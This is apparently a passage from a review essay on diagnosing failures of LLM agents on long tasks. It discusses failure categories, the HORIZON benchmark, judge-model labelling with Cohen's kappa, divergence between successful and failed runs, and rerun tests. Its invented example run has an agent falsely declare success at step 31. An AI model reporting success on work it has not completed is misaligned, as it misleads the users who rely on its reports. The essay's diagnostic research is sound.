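Each type of failure responded to a different repair. When Deng and colleagues gave one system documentation for its missing tools, it completed 38 percent of a set of short tasks instead of 27 percent. Adding difficulty estimates reduced the rate of complexity barriers from 58 to 27 percent and left the rate of capability gaps unchanged. These rates are presumably shares of a fixed number of runs, because shares of the remaining failures would have to add up to 100 percent, so one couldn't fall without the other rising.

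Deng and colleagues attribute the complexity barriers to agents being unable to estimate difficulty while they work. An agent that can't estimate whether an approach needs 3 steps or 30 can't reliably decide when to abandon it. They propose estimating difficulty from the number of steps remaining, the strength of the evidence, the share of the context window in use, and past success on the same branch.

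The improvement is good evidence that many of these agents had unused ability. It is weaker evidence that their failures had a single root cause, because a system that tracks evidence and remaining steps also gives the agent a kind of memory and plan, and either could account for part of the gain.

The labels also differ from the definitions used here, so some of the "capability gaps" would belong in another category. If a model succeeds once it has the right documentation, it had failed for lack of information, which is not a capability failure as the first section defines it.

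### Labeling failures on longer tasks

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied how failures change when a task gets longer. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, command-line work, databases and a simulated robot. It lengthens tasks in two ways:

- **Depth:** adding necessary steps within a task, such as checking a file's permissions before changing it.
- **Breadth:** joining several independent tasks into one.

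For breadth, the minimum number of actions is

H = H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₖ + ε,

where the first terms are the minimums for the separate tasks and ε is the extra work of coordinating them. Joining tasks of 8 and 6 actions with one check in between gives a minimum of 15.

For websites and command-line work, the researchers started with tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a trial run, so a missing basic skill is a less likely reason for it to fail a longer version. It is still a possible reason, because the model may not solve the original task reliably, and the added steps may require other skills.

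Success fell as tasks got longer in all four settings. On the robot tasks, a GPT-5 model's success rate fell from 93 percent at the shortest length to 41, 26 and 7 percent at longer ones. Context drift can't explain this decline, because the model wrote its entire plan before the robot moved and so had no growing history of actions and results. Longer tasks can evidently become much harder for other reasons, and the resulting decline can look like drift.

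Wang and colleagues collected 3,132 runs, of which 1,995 failed. A judge model read the failed runs and sorted the causes into seven categories: problems in the environment, misunderstood instructions, false assumptions, planning errors, forgotten constraints, accumulated mistakes and limited memory. Planning errors were the most common for both model families, at 64.9 percent of failures for GPT and 46.5 percent for Claude.

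To check the labels, they measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On 40 failed runs, the judge agreed more closely with one human (kappa 0.84) than two human experts agreed with each other (0.61). If chance agreement were 40 percent, these values would mean identical labels on about 90 and 77 percent of runs. This shows that the judge can apply the categories consistently, but not that the labels identify what caused the failures.

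The figures for memory are also inconsistent. In the main results, limited memory, forgotten constraints and false assumptions together account for 27.5 percent of failures, but the separate figures for the two model families imply about 15 percent. The evidence that memory failures become dominant on long tasks is therefore weaker than the evidence that planning errors are common.

A rerun could test individual labels. In one web task, the agent read that a canceled order had cost $365.42, then went back to the order history to look for the same amount. A researcher could restore the run just after the agent read the price and repeat the amount in the next prompt. If the agent then moved on to the rest of the task, but did not in reruns without the reminder, that would support labeling the error a memory failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that HORIZON never resumes a run from an intermediate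 state, so it has no such test.

### Finding the first wrong step

Restarting a run requires choosing a point to restart from. Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, find one by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task. They built ten websites that record which page an agent is on and what information it has revealed, then tested six agents on 1,800 tasks. The last state that a successful and a failed run have in common is the point where they part. The next actions place the failure in one of three groups:

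| Type | Successful run | Failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong branch | Continues with one action | Continues with a different action |
| Delayed commitment | Takes the final action | Keeps working |
| Premature commitment | Keeps working | Takes the final action |

For example, two bags may look identical in a list of search results, but only one comes from the seller the user wants. An agent that buys a bag without opening its page has committed too early.

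Wrong branches most often began when an agent opened an item's page, which accounted for 33 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the agent. When agents committed too early, they most often skipped opening an item or visiting another page. When they committed too late, OpenAI's agent mostly opened more items, while two of the smaller agents spent about half of their extra actions moving between pages.

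These comparisons are useful because both agents had revealed the same information when their runs diverged. But one may have taken 5 steps to get there and the other 25, so their contexts could be very different. The successful run may also come from another model, in which case it would show that the task was still solvable, but not that the failing model had the necessary skill.

The first difference isn't always the decisive error, since an agent can open the wrong page and then go back. The common state is a good place to restart the failing model, both with its original context and with a clean one.

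### Is staying on track itself a capability?

One could object that drift is just another thing the model can't do. Keeping a goal in mind, remembering results and abandoning a bad approach are all skills. On this view, a clean context gives the model an easier task rather than uncovering a hidden ability. Deng and colleagues call the inability to judge difficulty "a missing capability", and Wang and colleagues argue that failures on long tasks reflect limits on how well models generalize.

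The objection is right about an agent that works alone. If it loses track of the task in nine out of ten long runs, it can't do the job reliably, and knowing that it could do each step separately doesn't help the user.

The distinction matters more to someone trying to repair the agent. Tool documentation and difficulty estimates helped with different failures in the security tests. In the search experiments by Xia and colleagues, telling GLM-4.7 to continue barely changed how often its runs ended inconclusively, but shortening its history changed this a lot. Wang and colleagues also conclude that different failures need different remedies, though they think the failures share an underlying limit.

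However, how a run ends is a poor guide to the right repair. *Reveree* chose its repairs according to how runs ended, and rescued few of them. To predict which repair will work, researchers need to know the result of a test, not just whether the agent gave up or ran out of money.

Causes can also overlap. An agent might succeed in 10 percent of unchanged reruns, 40 percent with a clean context, and 70 percent when it is also given a missing fact. The clean context then seems to account for 30 points and the fact for another 30. But if the fact alone would have raised success to 55 percent, adding it first would make it seem to account for 45 points and the clean context for only 15. In that case, there is no single correct way to divide the failures between drift and missing information. The 30 percent of runs that still fail with both changes might reflect a lack of skill, a small budget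 or another cause that neither change addressed.

### Testing the invented run

In the invented run from the first section, the agent found the discount error, turned to an unrelated date warning and wrongly declared success at step 31 of 50. A good place to restart is just after step 9, when the agent had learned that the warning was irrelevant and had not yet changed any files. The researcher would first continue the run ten times without changes, as a control, and then apply the tests:

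- **Clean context:** The agent receives the task and its own diagnosis from step 7, but not the warning. If nine of ten continuations succeed, compared with two in the control, the model can write the repair and something in the original context drew it away. If it edits the right line but gets the calculation wrong every time, it probably lacks the skill.
- **Missing fact:** The scaffold repeats the diagnosis but leaves the rest of the history in place. This adds no new information, so an improvement would suggest that the agent had lost track of what it knew.
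- **Larger budget:** This should not help, because the agent left 19 steps unused. Even with an original cap of 20, raising it to 50 could simply have produced the same failure at step 31.
- **No early stop:** After step 31, the scaffold tells the agent to continue. A general instruction might send it back to the date warning. Telling it that the shop still subtracts the discount twice would probably help more, but this also supplies the result of a test that the agent never ran.
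- **Independent attempts:** The agent starts again from step 1 ten times. If six attempts succeed, the model clearly has the skill.

Ten failed attempts would be harder to interpret. An agent with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt fails ten times in a row about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Every attempt would also run the same tests and could trigger the same date warning, so all ten might fail because of a distraction that a clean context would remove.
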